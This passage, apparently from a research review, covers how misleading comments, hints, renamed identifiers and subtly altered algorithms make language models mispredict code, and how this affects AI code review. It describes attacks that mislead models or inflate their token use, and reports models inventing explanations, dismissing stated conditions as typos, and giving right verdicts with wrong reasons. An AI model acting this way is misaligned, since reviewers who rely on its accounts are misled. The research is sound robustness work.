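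QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, produced more than 32,000 tokens without settling on an answer on 4 of the 479 hinted problems. Lam and colleagues examined one of these reasoning chains by hand. The model first computed the correct output, then reached the hint, which didn't match, and traced the code again. After repeating this several times, it tried one possibility after another, made up explanations for the mismatch, and finally wrote "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

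The team counted words such as "hmm", "wait" and "perhaps" in this chain and found that the running total followed a quadratic curve almost exactly. The close fit is not very remarkable, since any word a model uses at a steadily rising rate will produce such a curve, and it comes from a single case. A runaway chain is also easier for the user to notice than a confident wrong answer. The runaway chains had little effect on accuracy. QwQ-32B's net loss from false hints was five problems, and the four runaway chains may account for most of it.

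False hints usually made the models use more computation. The average reasoning chain grew from 906 tokens to 2,597 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 1,518 to 3,713 for QwQ-32B. Both models generally reached the right answer, but anyone who can insert comments into a codebase could make a model use two or three times as many tokens to review it.

### Telling the model to ignore comments

An obvious defence is to tell the model to ignore comments. Lam and colleagues tried this on LiveCodeBench with three ordinary models. When the models answered directly, the instruction changed accuracy by at most two points. When they used a chain of thought, it raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on programs with false comments from 70.2% to 82.1%, still below the 92.1% it scored on the clean versions. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B gained two points or less.

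This result is similar to what Bernstein and colleagues found for altered patterns, where a warning made no difference on average. Instructions seem to help models somewhat if they work through the code, but do little for those that don't. Unfortunately, Lam and colleagues did not try the instruction on reasoning models, where it might fix problems like o3-mini's trouble with hints.

Deleting comments before the model sees the code is a more dependable defence against misleading ones. An ordinary parser can do this without affecting the program's behaviour. However, the reviewer also loses any true information in the comments, and misleading names and print statements remain because they are part of the program. A tool could also replace all the names with neutral ones, but models often do worse without the original names.

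### GPT-5.2's fall from 99% to 76%

The most striking evidence against frontier models comes from Spiess and colleagues, who edited the CRUXEval programs in two ways. For the rewritten versions, they swapped operands and blocks of code, converted between `for` and `while` loops, and inserted code that never runs. For the renamed versions, they took identifiers from 50 popular Python projects and assigned them at random, with common names more likely to be chosen. The renamed programs look like normal code, but the names have nothing to do with what the variables hold.

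| Model | Original | Rewritten | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on R1's output | 66.1% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9% | 34.6% | 34.6% |

GPT-5.2, a leading reasoning model, lost 23 points when the variable names were changed, but it was probably running with its reasoning switched off, as in the tests with new inputs. The prompt also told the models to give only the completed answer, so GPT-5.2 had little opportunity to write out steps in its reply. A model that reasons privately before replying can follow the same instruction and still work through the steps.

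The answer format can't explain the drop by itself, because the prompt was the same before and after the edits. More likely, the 99% was too high, and about 76% is what GPT-5.2 can do on these programs without reasoning. Rewriting the programs, renaming them, and changing only the prompt are unrelated changes, yet they all led to almost the same score. It would be quite a coincidence if each had made the task harder by the same amount.

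Other results fit this reading. In Lam and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored about 71% on CRUXEval when they answered directly, while every reasoning model scored at least 93%. A score of 76% is therefore about what a strong model would get by answering directly. The 99% could then come from training on the published problems, though nobody has shown this. Rerunning GPT-5.2 at medium or high effort would be a simple test, but Spiess and colleagues report no such run.

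If this is right, we can learn little from the study about how well reasoning protects a model. It also means that users of a model marketed for its reasoning may get no reasoning unless they change the default settings.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano are better evidence on reasoning models, assuming they were reasoning at their default settings. Rewriting lowered both models' scores more than renaming did. Gemini's score fell 0.9 points under renaming, which was not statistically significant, while Nano's fell nine points under rewriting, which clearly was.

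Both versions of Llama, with and without training on R1's output, lost between 7% and 9% of their original accuracy under each kind of edit. The training made the small model much better at the task but not noticeably less sensitive to the wording of the code.

### Taking the names away

He and colleagues studied the question with a different task. In their benchmark, TF-Bench, a model must work out the type of a function in Haskell, a language with a strict and well-understood type system. A function's type specifies what kinds of value it accepts and returns. The 188 functions come from Haskell's standard library, and each problem supplies the types of everything the function uses, so the answer follows by logic alone.

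Here is a simplified example. Suppose `even` takes an `Int` (a whole number) and returns a `Bool` (true or false), and `not` takes a `Bool` and returns a `Bool`. The problem is to find the type of `odd`:

`odd n = not (even n)`

The answer is `Int -> Bool`, meaning that `odd` takes a whole number and returns true or false. Most programmers would know this from the name. He and colleagues therefore made a second version of every problem in which neutral labels replace all the names, including the names of the types. Now `f1` takes a `T1` and returns a `T2`, `f2` takes a `T2` and returns a `T2`, and the function is

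`f3 f4 = f2 (f1 f4)`

The answer is `T1 -> T2`, and the steps to reach it are the same as before. A compiler checks whether the model's answer is equivalent to the correct one, so an answer that differs only in the names of its type variables counts as right.

The robustness score is the accuracy without meaningful names divided by the accuracy with them:

robustness score = accuracy without names ÷ accuracy with names.

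A model that ignored names completely would score 100%. He et al. tested 64 models, running each three times, and none of the leading models came close to that score.

| Model | Reasoning | With names | Without names | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | on | 81.9% | 52.7% | 64.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | on | 90.4% | 55.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 83.5% | 51.1% | 61.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | off | 85.5% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
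| o3-mini | on | 90.4% | 48.4% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | on | 86.7% | 44.2% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | off | 84.6% | 38.1% | 45.1% |

The score needs careful interpretation because it is a ratio. OpenAI's o3 ranks first partly because it did worse than most of the others when it had the names. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more problems than o3 in both versions but has a lower score. Accuracy without names is more useful to someone who has to rely on the answers.

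The reasoning models did better than the others on the whole, but with exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no reasoning mode, was slightly more accurate without names than o3-mini and well ahead of DeepSeek-R1. Comparing different models in this way raises the same difficulty as in *TREAT*, but He and colleagues also tested three models with reasoning both on and off:

| Model | With names, off → on | Without names, off → on |
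|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.2% → 83.5% | 30.3% → 51.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.8% → 90.4% | 46.8% → 55.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.5% → 86.7% | 35.6% → 44.2% |

This is some of the cleanest evidence that reasoning itself helps. In all three models, turning reasoning on added more points when the names were missing than when they were present. To measure "reasoning effectiveness", He and colleagues divide the gain without names by the gain with names, which gives 3.9 for Gemini, 3.4 for Claude and 1.4 for Qwen. The exact ratios probably don't mean much, because the models were already near 80% or 90% with names and had little left to gain, and dividing by a small gain makes the ratio large. But all three ratios are above 1, as one would expect if reasoning partly replaces the help that the names gave.

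Reasoning only partly made up for the missing names. Even with reasoning on, all three models lost more than 30 points of accuracy when the names were removed. Some of this drop may reflect lost recall rather than poor logic, because Haskell's standard library has been public for decades and a model may recall a well-known function's type without working it out. If so, the models' accuracy with names overstates their reasoning ability, as GPT-5.2's 99% may do. Still, without names, the best model failed on more than four in ten problems, even though they contained all the information it needed.

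Further training on code did not reliably help. Codestral, a coding version of the open model Mistral 22B, gained two points with names and lost more than eight without them. Four of the six other code-trained models gained without names, one by 25 points. The three models trained further on mathematics all improved more without names than with them. He and colleagues suggest that mathematical training strengthens general deduction while training on code can increase a model's dependence on names, but so few models provide only weak evidence for this.

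### Cues compared with structural rewrites

Cluttering the code and adding false statements to it do about equal harm to ordinary models that answer directly. In Lam and colleagues' tests, each lowered scores by 11 to 14 points. Reasoning models mostly handle the clutter but remain vulnerable to false statements. In *TREAT*, the seven reasoning models' scores fell by 2.6% with structural edits and 7.4% with false comments. For o3-mini at high effort, scores fell by 0.2 points with clutter and 28 points with false statements.

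A plausible reason is that clutter makes the trace longer, which a model that follows the code step by step can handle by taking more steps, whereas a false comment adds no steps but forces the model to choose between the comment and the code. Comments are true in most code, which gives the model a reason to trust them. o3-mini's results with hints suggest that more computation alone does not resolve this conflict.

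The rule has exceptions. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro lost more accuracy to structural rewrites than to irrelevant names, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost more to structural edits than to false comments. A wrong name is also a weaker cue than a false sentence, because it suggests what a variable holds but not what the result is. *CodeCrash* and *TREAT* scored only the predicted output, so a model got no credit for pointing out a false comment, even though that could be the most valuable part of the answer for a reviewer.

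These studies can't provide a single figure for how much reasoning helps, because the results depend heavily on the task. When Lam and colleagues asked ordinary models for an input that would produce a given output, false comments raised direct accuracy by about 4% on average. Many inputs are usually acceptable, and the comments led the models to simple ones that happened to work. In TF-Bench, replacing the original names with neutral ones did more harm than misleading text did to most reasoning models in other studies, probably because the original names gave away so much of the answer.

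The same kind of edit can affect the same model differently on different programs. False hints lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 0.6 points on LiveCodeBench and by almost six on the exercises in *TREAT*. Changing the reasoning budget can reverse a result, as it did for o3-mini, and Spiess and colleagues do not state what budget they used. The models span at least two generations, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, and the newest ones often had reasoning on while the older ones answered directly. An average across these studies would mostly reflect which models and settings each team chose.

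## How reasoning steps catch or miss a change

Accuracy figures show how often a model is wrong about a program, but not where its reasoning went wrong. To avoid being misled by familiar-looking code, a model has to follow each line as written and track the program's state (the current value of each variable). If this produces a different result from the usual one for code that looks like this, the model also has to keep the result it traced.

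Written steps help because a language model generates each word from the text before it, including its own earlier steps. Once it has written that a list is now `[1, 3, 2]`, it can work out the next step from that list instead of guessing the final value in one go. But the rest of the text also affects the next step. If the model has written "this is bubble sort", it is presumably more likely to continue with "so the list is now sorted".

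### A bubble sort that stops one comparison early

Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, comparing neighbouring items and swapping any pair that is in the wrong order. In the usual version the inner loop runs over `range(n-i-1)`. Here someone has changed the 1 to a 2:

```
def bubble_sort(a):
    n = len(a)
    for i in range(n):
        for j in range(n-i-2):
            if a[j] > a[j+1]:
                a[j], a[j+1] = a[j+1], a[j]
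    return a
```

In Python, `range(k)` counts from 0 up to k − 1, and it is empty if k is 0 or less. For the input `[3, 1, 2]`, a reasoning trace that tracks the state could look like this:

> n is 3 and the list is [3, 1, 2].
> i = 0: the inner loop is range(1), so j is only 0. 3 > 1, so swap. The list is [1, 3, 2].
> i = 1: range(0) is empty.
> i = 2: range(-1) is empty.
> The function returns [1, 3, 2].

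A trace that relies on the familiar pattern could look like this:

> This is bubble sort. It compares neighbouring items and swaps them until the list is in order.
> The sorted list is [1, 2, 3].

The second trace is accurate about bubble sort in general, but it doesn't use the loop bound in this program. The usual version would have made one more comparison in the first pass, between 3 and 2, and returned `[1, 2, 3]`.

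The altered function sorts every item except the last, which it leaves in place, so the result is right only if the largest item was already at the end. For three different numbers, that is true of two of the six possible orders. One of them is `[2, 1, 3]`, so testing a model on that list would not show whether it had read the bound.

A model can get this right without tracing every comparison. It could infer that `j` never goes above n − 3, so the function never compares the last item with anything. This is also a shortcut, but it is based on the program's own text.

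The two traces are illustrations, not recorded model output. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, describe a very similar case, a standard sort with slightly changed loop bounds, and write that models often guess that the output is the sorted list. They cite earlier studies for this claim and did not test it themselves.

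### Naming the pattern without checking it

In the simplest failure, shown in the second trace, the model identifies the algorithm and reports what that algorithm normally does. This could explain most of the errors under Familiar Pattern Attacks.

An older study of ordinary models provides more direct evidence. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected incorrect programs that language models had written and that had passed a weak check. They gave models these programs without the original problem statement and asked for the output on a particular input. Models other than GPT-4 often gave the output that a correct program would have produced, in some cases more often than the actual output. GPT-4 made this mistake much less often, but it still did noticeably worse on inputs where the program gave the wrong output.

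One of GPT-4's chains of thought shows that the problem can be subtler than skipping a line. The function was supposed to check whether every opening bracket has a matching closing one, but it began like this:

`if ")" in brackets: return False`

The input `()` contains a closing bracket, so the function immediately returns false. GPT-4 reached the line that checks for this and noted the closing bracket. It then wrote that the condition would not make the function return false, because the bracket came after an opening one. A sensible bracket checker would work that way, but this line has no such exception. Telling GPT-4 to look at every line would not have helped, because it had looked at this one.

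An earlier test made the conflict explicit. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, took 1,000 Python functions from GitHub and put a line before each that swapped two built-in functions, for example:

`len, print = print, len`

After this line, a program has to call `print` to get the length of a list. The team compared the probabilities each model assigned to two versions of the function, one that respected the swap and one that ignored it. Every model assigned a higher probability to the version that ignored the swap, and in some families, including OpenAI's GPT-3, this preference was stronger in the larger models. The team also showed chat models both versions and asked them to pick the correct one. GPT-4 was right less than 4% of the time and Anthropic's Claude models 10% to 18%. Picking at random would have given 50%, so the errors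 came more from a bias towards the familiar answer than from confusion about the question.

These models did not use long reasoning, and in the main test they couldn't write any steps. The results are good evidence of how strongly familiar code influenced models in 2023, but we can infer little from them about current models.

### Familiar symbols with new meanings

A newer benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, tests whether reasoning overcomes this pull. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models programs in a small version of C, with a complete set of formal rules for what each symbol does. The models had to predict the final value of every variable.

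One condition used the normal rules. Another swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant "greater than". A third replaced the symbols with characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, which only the rules defined.

The team wrote the rules in two formats, K and a more detailed one called "small-step". The table gives accuracy on short human-written programs, first with K and then with small-step rules.

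| Model | Normal meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to reason | 75% / 77% | 3% / 2% | 56% / 48% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's output | 93% / 95% | 21% / 3% | 72% / 77% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% / 98% | 71% / 7% | 82% / 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% / 100% | 41% / 63% | 84% / 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% / 100% | 79% / 79% | 94% / 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 99% | 97% / 98% | 94% / 100% |

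The last two columns are the most useful to compare because both require the model to look up what a symbol means, but the model has already learned a different meaning only for the swapped symbols. With small-step rules, QwQ-32B got 86% right when the symbols were new and 7% when familiar symbols had swapped meanings. It could evidently follow the rules, but mostly didn't when they contradicted what it had learned.

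The main experiments on altered patterns lacked this kind of control. It supports the idea that familiarity itself causes errors, at least for single symbols. But misreading `+` is a different mistake from misreading a whole algorithm. In the bubble sort, every symbol has its normal meaning, and a model could do badly on swapped symbols and still read the loop bound correctly.

Prompting ordinary models for a chain of thought helped a great deal with normal meanings but hardly at all with swapped ones. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 29% to 75% under the normal K rules, but went from 4% to 3% under the swapped rules. The steps made the model better at running the program according to the wrong rules. Models trained to reason did better, but unevenly, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost unaffected by the swap.

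Even Gemini's resistance depended on the programs being short. Thimmaiah and colleagues also automatically generated much longer programs, with a median of 794 lines. On these, Gemini scored 69% with normal meanings and 26% or 39% with swapped ones, depending on the format of the rules.

Redefining symbols is an ordinary feature of Python, which lets programmers decide what `+` does for their own types of object. Thimmaiah and colleagues give an example in which adding 10 and 3 produces 7. A reviewer who assumes that `+` adds would misread such a program.

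Predicting every variable is so demanding that errors may reveal little about which rules the model was following, so Marinov and colleagues set an easier task in the same language. The model had to decide whether a program runs successfully and, if not, which rule it breaks. The researchers inserted one of five errors into otherwise valid programs, such as a division by zero or a `break` outside a loop. On short human-written programs, the version of Qwen 32B trained on R1's output scored 98% or 99% with normal meanings and 71% or 77% with swapped ones.

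Much of that fall may come from a single kind of error. The swap exchanges multiplication and division, so a division by zero looks like a harmless multiplication by zero. One program in six contained this error, so a model that missed all of them would drop by about 17 points from this error alone. Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap. They also report that the most common mistake on the short programs was to approve an invalid one, which is more dangerous in code review than rejecting a valid one.

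### Noticing the change and dismissing it

A model can also notice something unusual and decide that it must be a mistake. In the bubble sort, it might write that the bound "should be n-i-1", treat the 2 as a typo and continue with the corrected function. That comment would be useful to the programmer, but it would be wrong as a prediction of what the program does.

The best evidence comes from mathematics and puzzles. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed a condition in well-known problems so that the answer was different. The set contains 84 mathematics problems, adapted from the American competition AIME and the MATH500 benchmark, and 80 puzzles based on ten classics. One puzzle resembles the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between pegs, but states that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem. A reasoning model took this statement to be a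 typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi instead.

Jang and colleagues call this "input distrust" and describe two related habits. Models reinterpret a clear condition until it fits the familiar problem, or they attend to only some of the instructions. Four of the models they tested have a thinking mode that users can turn on and off:

| Model | Altered AIME, off → on | Altered MATH500, off → on | Altered puzzles, off → on |
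|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4% → 29.6% | 47.1% → 30.6% | 67.7% → 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7% → 20.8% | 53.5% → 23.3% | 64.5% → 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% → 46.1% | 49.8% → 48.0% | 65.9% → 65.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7% → 46.7% | 36.0% → 32.0% | 73.3% → 52.8% |

Turning thinking on lowered accuracy in all twelve comparisons. The smaller drops are within the margin of error, but those for both Qwen models and for Claude on the puzzles are well outside it. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in every case, so "off" means a shorter, prompted chain of thought.

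By contrast, thinking helped three of these models on TF-Bench, especially when the familiar names were missing. Long reasoning may help a model when familiar cues are missing and hurt it when they are misleading, but the tasks differ in many ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The puzzles are a somewhat unfair test because people make typos. Someone who sends a classic puzzle with one odd word in it may want the answer to the classic version, and Jang and colleagues accept that giving that answer is not always wrong. This excuse applies less to code, because Python runs the loop bound as written, whatever the programmer meant.

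Telling Qwen3-32B to take the text literally helped somewhat. All three versions of a prompt note saying that the problem contained no typos and that the model should follow the instructions improved its accuracy on the altered problems. The best version raised accuracy from 29.6% to 42.7% on AIME and from 30.6% to 40.5% on MATH500 without reducing it on the original problems, though most answers to the altered problems were still wrong. The note helped more than the warning about altered patterns did with ordinary models, perhaps because it addressed a specific justification in the model's reasoning.

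For code, the evidence that models notice and dismiss changes is thin. In an example from Gu and colleagues, GPT-4 had to judge whether a program was correct. The program compared letters with a list of lower-case consonants. GPT-4 pointed out that the program would miss capitals, then approved it on the assumption that nobody would enter any, but the program failed one of the examples in its own specification. This is close to the vowel check with the missing `u`, but it is one case from a non-reasoning model. It is reasonable to guess that reasoning models also dismiss altered patterns in this way, and someone with access to their full traces could check.

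### Losing track of the state

A model can take the code exactly as written and still make a slip in the middle of a long trace. Suppose it gets each comparison wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. The chance that k comparisons are all right is then

(1 − e)ᵏ.

The altered bubble sort makes one comparison for a list of three items, 36 for ten and 4,851 for a hundred. If the model makes a mistake once in a thousand comparisons, its chance of completing the trace without error is 99.9%, 96% and 0.8% respectively. These figures are too pessimistic, because real models correct themselves and some mistakes don't affect the result. But they show why a model that traces short functions almost perfectly may be no use on long ones.

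Experiments support this for code. Spiess and colleagues found that models were generally less accurate the more decisions a program made as it ran. A loop whose body tests two conditions, for example, makes three decisions on each pass, including whether to continue. In tests by Thimmaiah and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with normal K rules was 100% on the short human-written programs, 94% on medium-length ones and 69% on the long generated ones.

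Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, tested small open models on programs that a tool had cut into blocks, with an extra variable that determines which block runs next. The programs do the same thing as before, but a reader has to track that variable to know the order. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output fell from 63.8% to 57.0%. Across the models, accuracy on the Python programs was lower when there were more blocks to choose from. The correlation was weak (−0.196) but appeared in all seven models.

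The reasoning traces, however, were barely longer for the programs with more blocks. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had trouble reconstructing the state and were not just writing more. The models may also have failed to detect that these programs needed more steps.

Slips of this kind are less useful to an attacker than a familiar pattern. A long calculation may well produce a wrong answer, but the attacker can't easily predict what it will be. With an altered bubble sort, the attacker knows that a misled model will report a sorted list and can arrange the rest of the program around that. The two might also combine, though this is a conjecture, if a model's trace starts to skip steps in a long loop and the model fills the gap with what the algorithm usually returns.

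### Doubting a correct result

A model could trace the bubble sort correctly, arrive at `[1, 3, 2]`, and then discard that correct result because a sorting function is supposed to return a sorted list.

A model that finds an unexpected result is often right to suspect its own reasoning, though. Suppose one in 1,000 familiar-looking functions has been altered, and the model makes a slip in 2% of its traces. Out of 1,000 functions, about 20 traces then go wrong through the model's own mistakes, while only one function is really different. Rechecking the line `range(n-i-2)` would settle the question, but replacing the result with the expected one would hide the change. The rarity of altered functions helps an attacker because it makes this replacement look reasonable.

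Jang and colleagues found something similar in a puzzle about rabbits. In the original, a pair of rabbits breeds every month, which produces the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A model without long reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning but dismissed it as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

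To see how common this drift is, the team split each trace into paragraphs and used a text-similarity model to compare each paragraph with two solutions, one for the original problem and one for the altered problem. The "contamination ratio" is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Ratios up to about 40% made little difference to accuracy, but above that accuracy fell sharply. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the later parts were more contaminated than the earlier ones.

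That last finding fits gradual reversion but doesn't prove it. A trace that ends with the answer to the original problem will resemble the original solution near its end, whatever caused the mistake. The ratio also can't distinguish a model that had the right result and abandoned it from one that never had it.

In code, the nearest recorded case is QwQ-32B's runaway trace from *CodeCrash*, but the doubt there came from a false comment, not a familiar algorithm. It is therefore still a conjecture that reasoning models can trace code correctly and then revert to the usual behaviour of a well-known function, though the puzzle results make it plausible.

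### Whether more thinking helps

Giving models more time should help if they fail because they skip steps. If they fail because they explain away what they have seen, more time may give them more opportunities to do so. There is evidence for both.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) let the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models reason for longer under a variety of attacks. Although the models had no special training against these attacks, robustness generally improved, and in many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero. The team also reports important exceptions and some settings where extra reasoning did not make the models more reliable.

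In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, so it isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) examines whether longer reasoning can lower accuracy. It reports that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests when they reasoned for longer. They also showed little decline on tasks from an earlier competition, which had been chosen because larger models did worse on them. The researchers then designed five new tasks to find conditions under which longer reasoning does lower accuracy, and found some. This proves that the effect exists, but not how common it is, because the tasks were built to produce it. The competition results are also a reason not to apply the 2023 finding about swapped Python functions to reasoning length. That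 finding concerned larger models, which seem to fail in different ways from models that reason for longer.

The most relevant measurements are again those of Jang and colleagues, who stopped Qwen3-32B's thinking after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer. They tried this on both the altered and the original problems:

| Thinking allowed | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
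|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2,000 tokens) | 51.5% | 28.7% | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| Medium (6,000 for AIME, 4,000 for MATH500) | 39.7% | 50.0% | 36.0% | 76.5% |
| High (10,000 for AIME, 6,000 for MATH500) | 36.0% | 57.4% | 34.0% | 81.0% |
| No early stop | 29.6% | 72.8% | 30.6% | 85.5% |

Each increase in thinking improved accuracy on the original problems and reduced it on the altered ones. A user who doesn't know which kind of problem they have can't choose a setting that is good for both.

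The results on altered AIME problems don't justify limiting a model's thinking in code review, because many of those problems seem to be easier than the originals. With 2,000 tokens, the model solved 51.5% of the altered problems and only 28.7% of the original ones. Short thinking was enough for the easier problems, and longer thinking could only do harm. But an altered function usually takes about as much work to trace as the familiar one, so cutting the trace short could easily make a model guess the familiar result.

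The OpenAI results don't transfer directly to code either. In many attacks on language models, the attacker tries to make the model break a rule it was trained to follow, and more reasoning time lets the model recall and apply that rule. Altered code instead tests whether the model calculates correctly, so more time helps only if the model uses it on the line that changed.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests a possible explanation for the mixed results. It hypothesizes that extra reasoning helps more when the model's training data resembles the components of the attacked input. In the main example, an open model that reads both images and text gained little robustness from extra reasoning. After researchers trained the part that processes images to resist attacks, the same extra reasoning helped significantly. If this holds for code, a model that misreads the loop bound at the start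 won't gain much from thinking longer. But images and programs are very different inputs, and the hypothesis has not had a comparable test on code.

The clearest comparison for code is still o3-mini in *CodeCrash*, where higher reasoning effort reduced the harm from false comments but increased the harm from false hints. Running the same altered patterns on one reasoning model at several effort levels would test the effect of effort much more directly. Until someone does, the safest assumption is that a model needs enough thinking to finish tracing the code, and that further thinking may help or harm.

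### What a trace reveals about the checks made

A reader of the full trace can easily spot some of these failures. If the trace names an algorithm but includes no values from the program, the model has probably not checked the details. Words such as "typo" or "presumably they meant" suggest that the model has corrected the code, and a result that appears and later disappears is a sign of reversion. Jang and colleagues suggest using patterns like these to detect contamination when nobody knows the right answer.

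A trace full of values is more reassuring, but it can be wrong in a way that is hard to see. Consider this one for the altered bubble sort:

> i = 0, j = 0: 3 > 1, so swap. The list is [1, 3, 2].
> i = 0, j = 1: 3 > 2, so swap. The list is [1, 2, 3].
> The remaining passes change nothing. The function returns [1, 2, 3].

The trace is wrong because `j` never reaches 1 in this program, though it looks careful and every comparison in it is correct. The model has traced the usual bubble sort, and a reader will only discover this by working out the loop bound independently. A trace is only useful as evidence if it shows where each number came from, for example by stating that n − i − 2 is 1. A reviewer could ask the model to write out every loop bound and condition with its values filled in, which would at least make the important lines quick to check.

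A missing step doesn't prove that a model overlooked a line, because the model can take a line into account without writing about it. A written step also may not be the one that produced the answer. When Thimmaiah and colleagues asked for complete traces, with every rule and every intermediate state, seven of the 11 models never produced a fully correct one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with between 25% and 35% correct depending on the rules, although it predicted the final values almost perfectly for the same programs. One wrong rule number was enough to make a whole trace count as wrong, and Marinov and colleagues found models that explained an error correctly and then cited the neighbouring rule. Still, correct answers with faulty traces were common, so a faulty trace doesn't reliably mean a wrong answer.

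Users who see only a summary of the reasoning can't make these checks, but publishing the full trace can make the model easier to attack. Wu and Xiang found that when attackers could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A company can show traces to its own reviewers without showing them to whoever submitted the code. But attackers can run their own copy of an open model and read its reasoning before they submit anything.

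## Vulnerability detection and code review

Errors in a security review can do more harm than errors in predicting a program's output on a benchmark, which only lower the model's score. A model that misjudges code in a review can let an exploitable flaw into a product or send a programmer to repair something that works. Review is also a much broader task than output prediction, because a reviewer wants to know whether any input could make the program do something dangerous, not just what it returns for one input.

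Answers to this question are also harder to score. A function might return any of thousands of values, so a model seldom guesses the right one. But there are only two verdicts, "safe" and "vulnerable", and if half the test programs are vulnerable, random guessing gets half of them right. A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Running the program doesn't always show which verdict is right, because a vulnerability may appear only on an input that nobody has tried.

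*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A C function copied text with `strncpy` and could read past the end of the memory that held the text. Claude correctly reported a vulnerability, but it blamed a call to `sprintf` and praised the `strncpy` line as good practice. A programmer acting on this report would change the wrong line and leave the flaw in place. C programmers learn early that `sprintf` is dangerous because it doesn't check how much it writes, while `strncpy` has a reputation as a safer way to copy. We would expect this report if Claude judged each function by its reputation, though one example can't establish that it did.

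### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

To find out how common this is, Lu and colleagues tested ten models on 114 real vulnerabilities from open-source projects, each before and after its fix, for a total of 228 samples. The models also saw related code, such as the functions that call the vulnerable one. They had to say whether each sample was vulnerable and name the root cause. A basic prompt supplied only the code, while a guided prompt also named a type of weakness, such as reading past the end of a buffer, and asked whether the code had it.

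To grade the explanations, GPT-5 first drafted a reference explanation for each vulnerability from bug reports, fixes and developers' discussions, and human experts verified all 114. GPT-5 then compared each model's root cause with the one in the reference. It recorded a mismatch if the model gave a different cause, pointed to the wrong variable or check, left out an essential step or gave only a generic explanation. It did not grade the intermediate steps, so an explanation could pass even if one of them was wrong. When people checked 400 of these judgements, they overturned 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches.

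The models gave the wrong explanation for 725 (30.3%) of their 2,394 correct verdicts. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% with the guided one. Correcting for the judge's errors would lower the overall figure only to about 29%. Reasoning models also gave wrong explanations. Grok-4, a reasoning model from xAI, did so for 39 of its 128 correct verdicts with the basic prompt.

However, the 2,394 correct verdicts were only 52.5% of all the answers, and half the samples were vulnerable, so the models as a group did little better than chance. A model that is mostly guessing will often be right without being able to explain why, so the 30.3% partly reflects how hard the task was. It would probably be lower for a model that got 90% of the verdicts right. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B with the basic prompt flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable samples but found the right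 cause in fewer than 10%.

Lu and colleagues also measured how often a model both explained the flaw in the vulnerable version and handled the fixed version correctly. Every model did both for fewer than 30% of the pairs. They conclude that models that identify a vulnerability fail to understand its fix more than 70% of the time. The figure doesn't support this, because the failures include pairs in which the model never found the vulnerability.

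Lu and colleagues sorted the wrong explanations into 12 kinds. The most common were misreading what the code does and ignoring evidence against the conclusion, such as a check that already prevents the problem. Made-up variables and functions were less common. Mistakes also tended to build on each other, as when a misread branch supplied a false premise for the next step.

### Rewriting the vulnerable programs

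Because code with real vulnerabilities is hard to rewrite automatically without changing what it does, Lu and colleagues tested meaning-preserving rewrites on 100 programs from the Juliet test suite, a public collection of small programs with known flaws. They removed comments and names that gave the answer away, then applied 26 kinds of transformation, such as renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. They kept the lines that caused each flaw unchanged, and two people checked that every program still behaved as before.

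Their measure combines two quantities. Recall is the share of vulnerable programs for which the model gave both the right verdict and the right cause. Precision is the number of those successes divided by the successes plus the false alarms on safe programs. The combined score is

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A model gets a high reasoning F1 score, as Lu and colleagues call it, only if it explains most of the flaws and raises few false alarms. Calling it the "explanation score" avoids confusion with reasoning models.

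| Model | Reasoning model | Basic prompt, original → rewritten | Guided prompt, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
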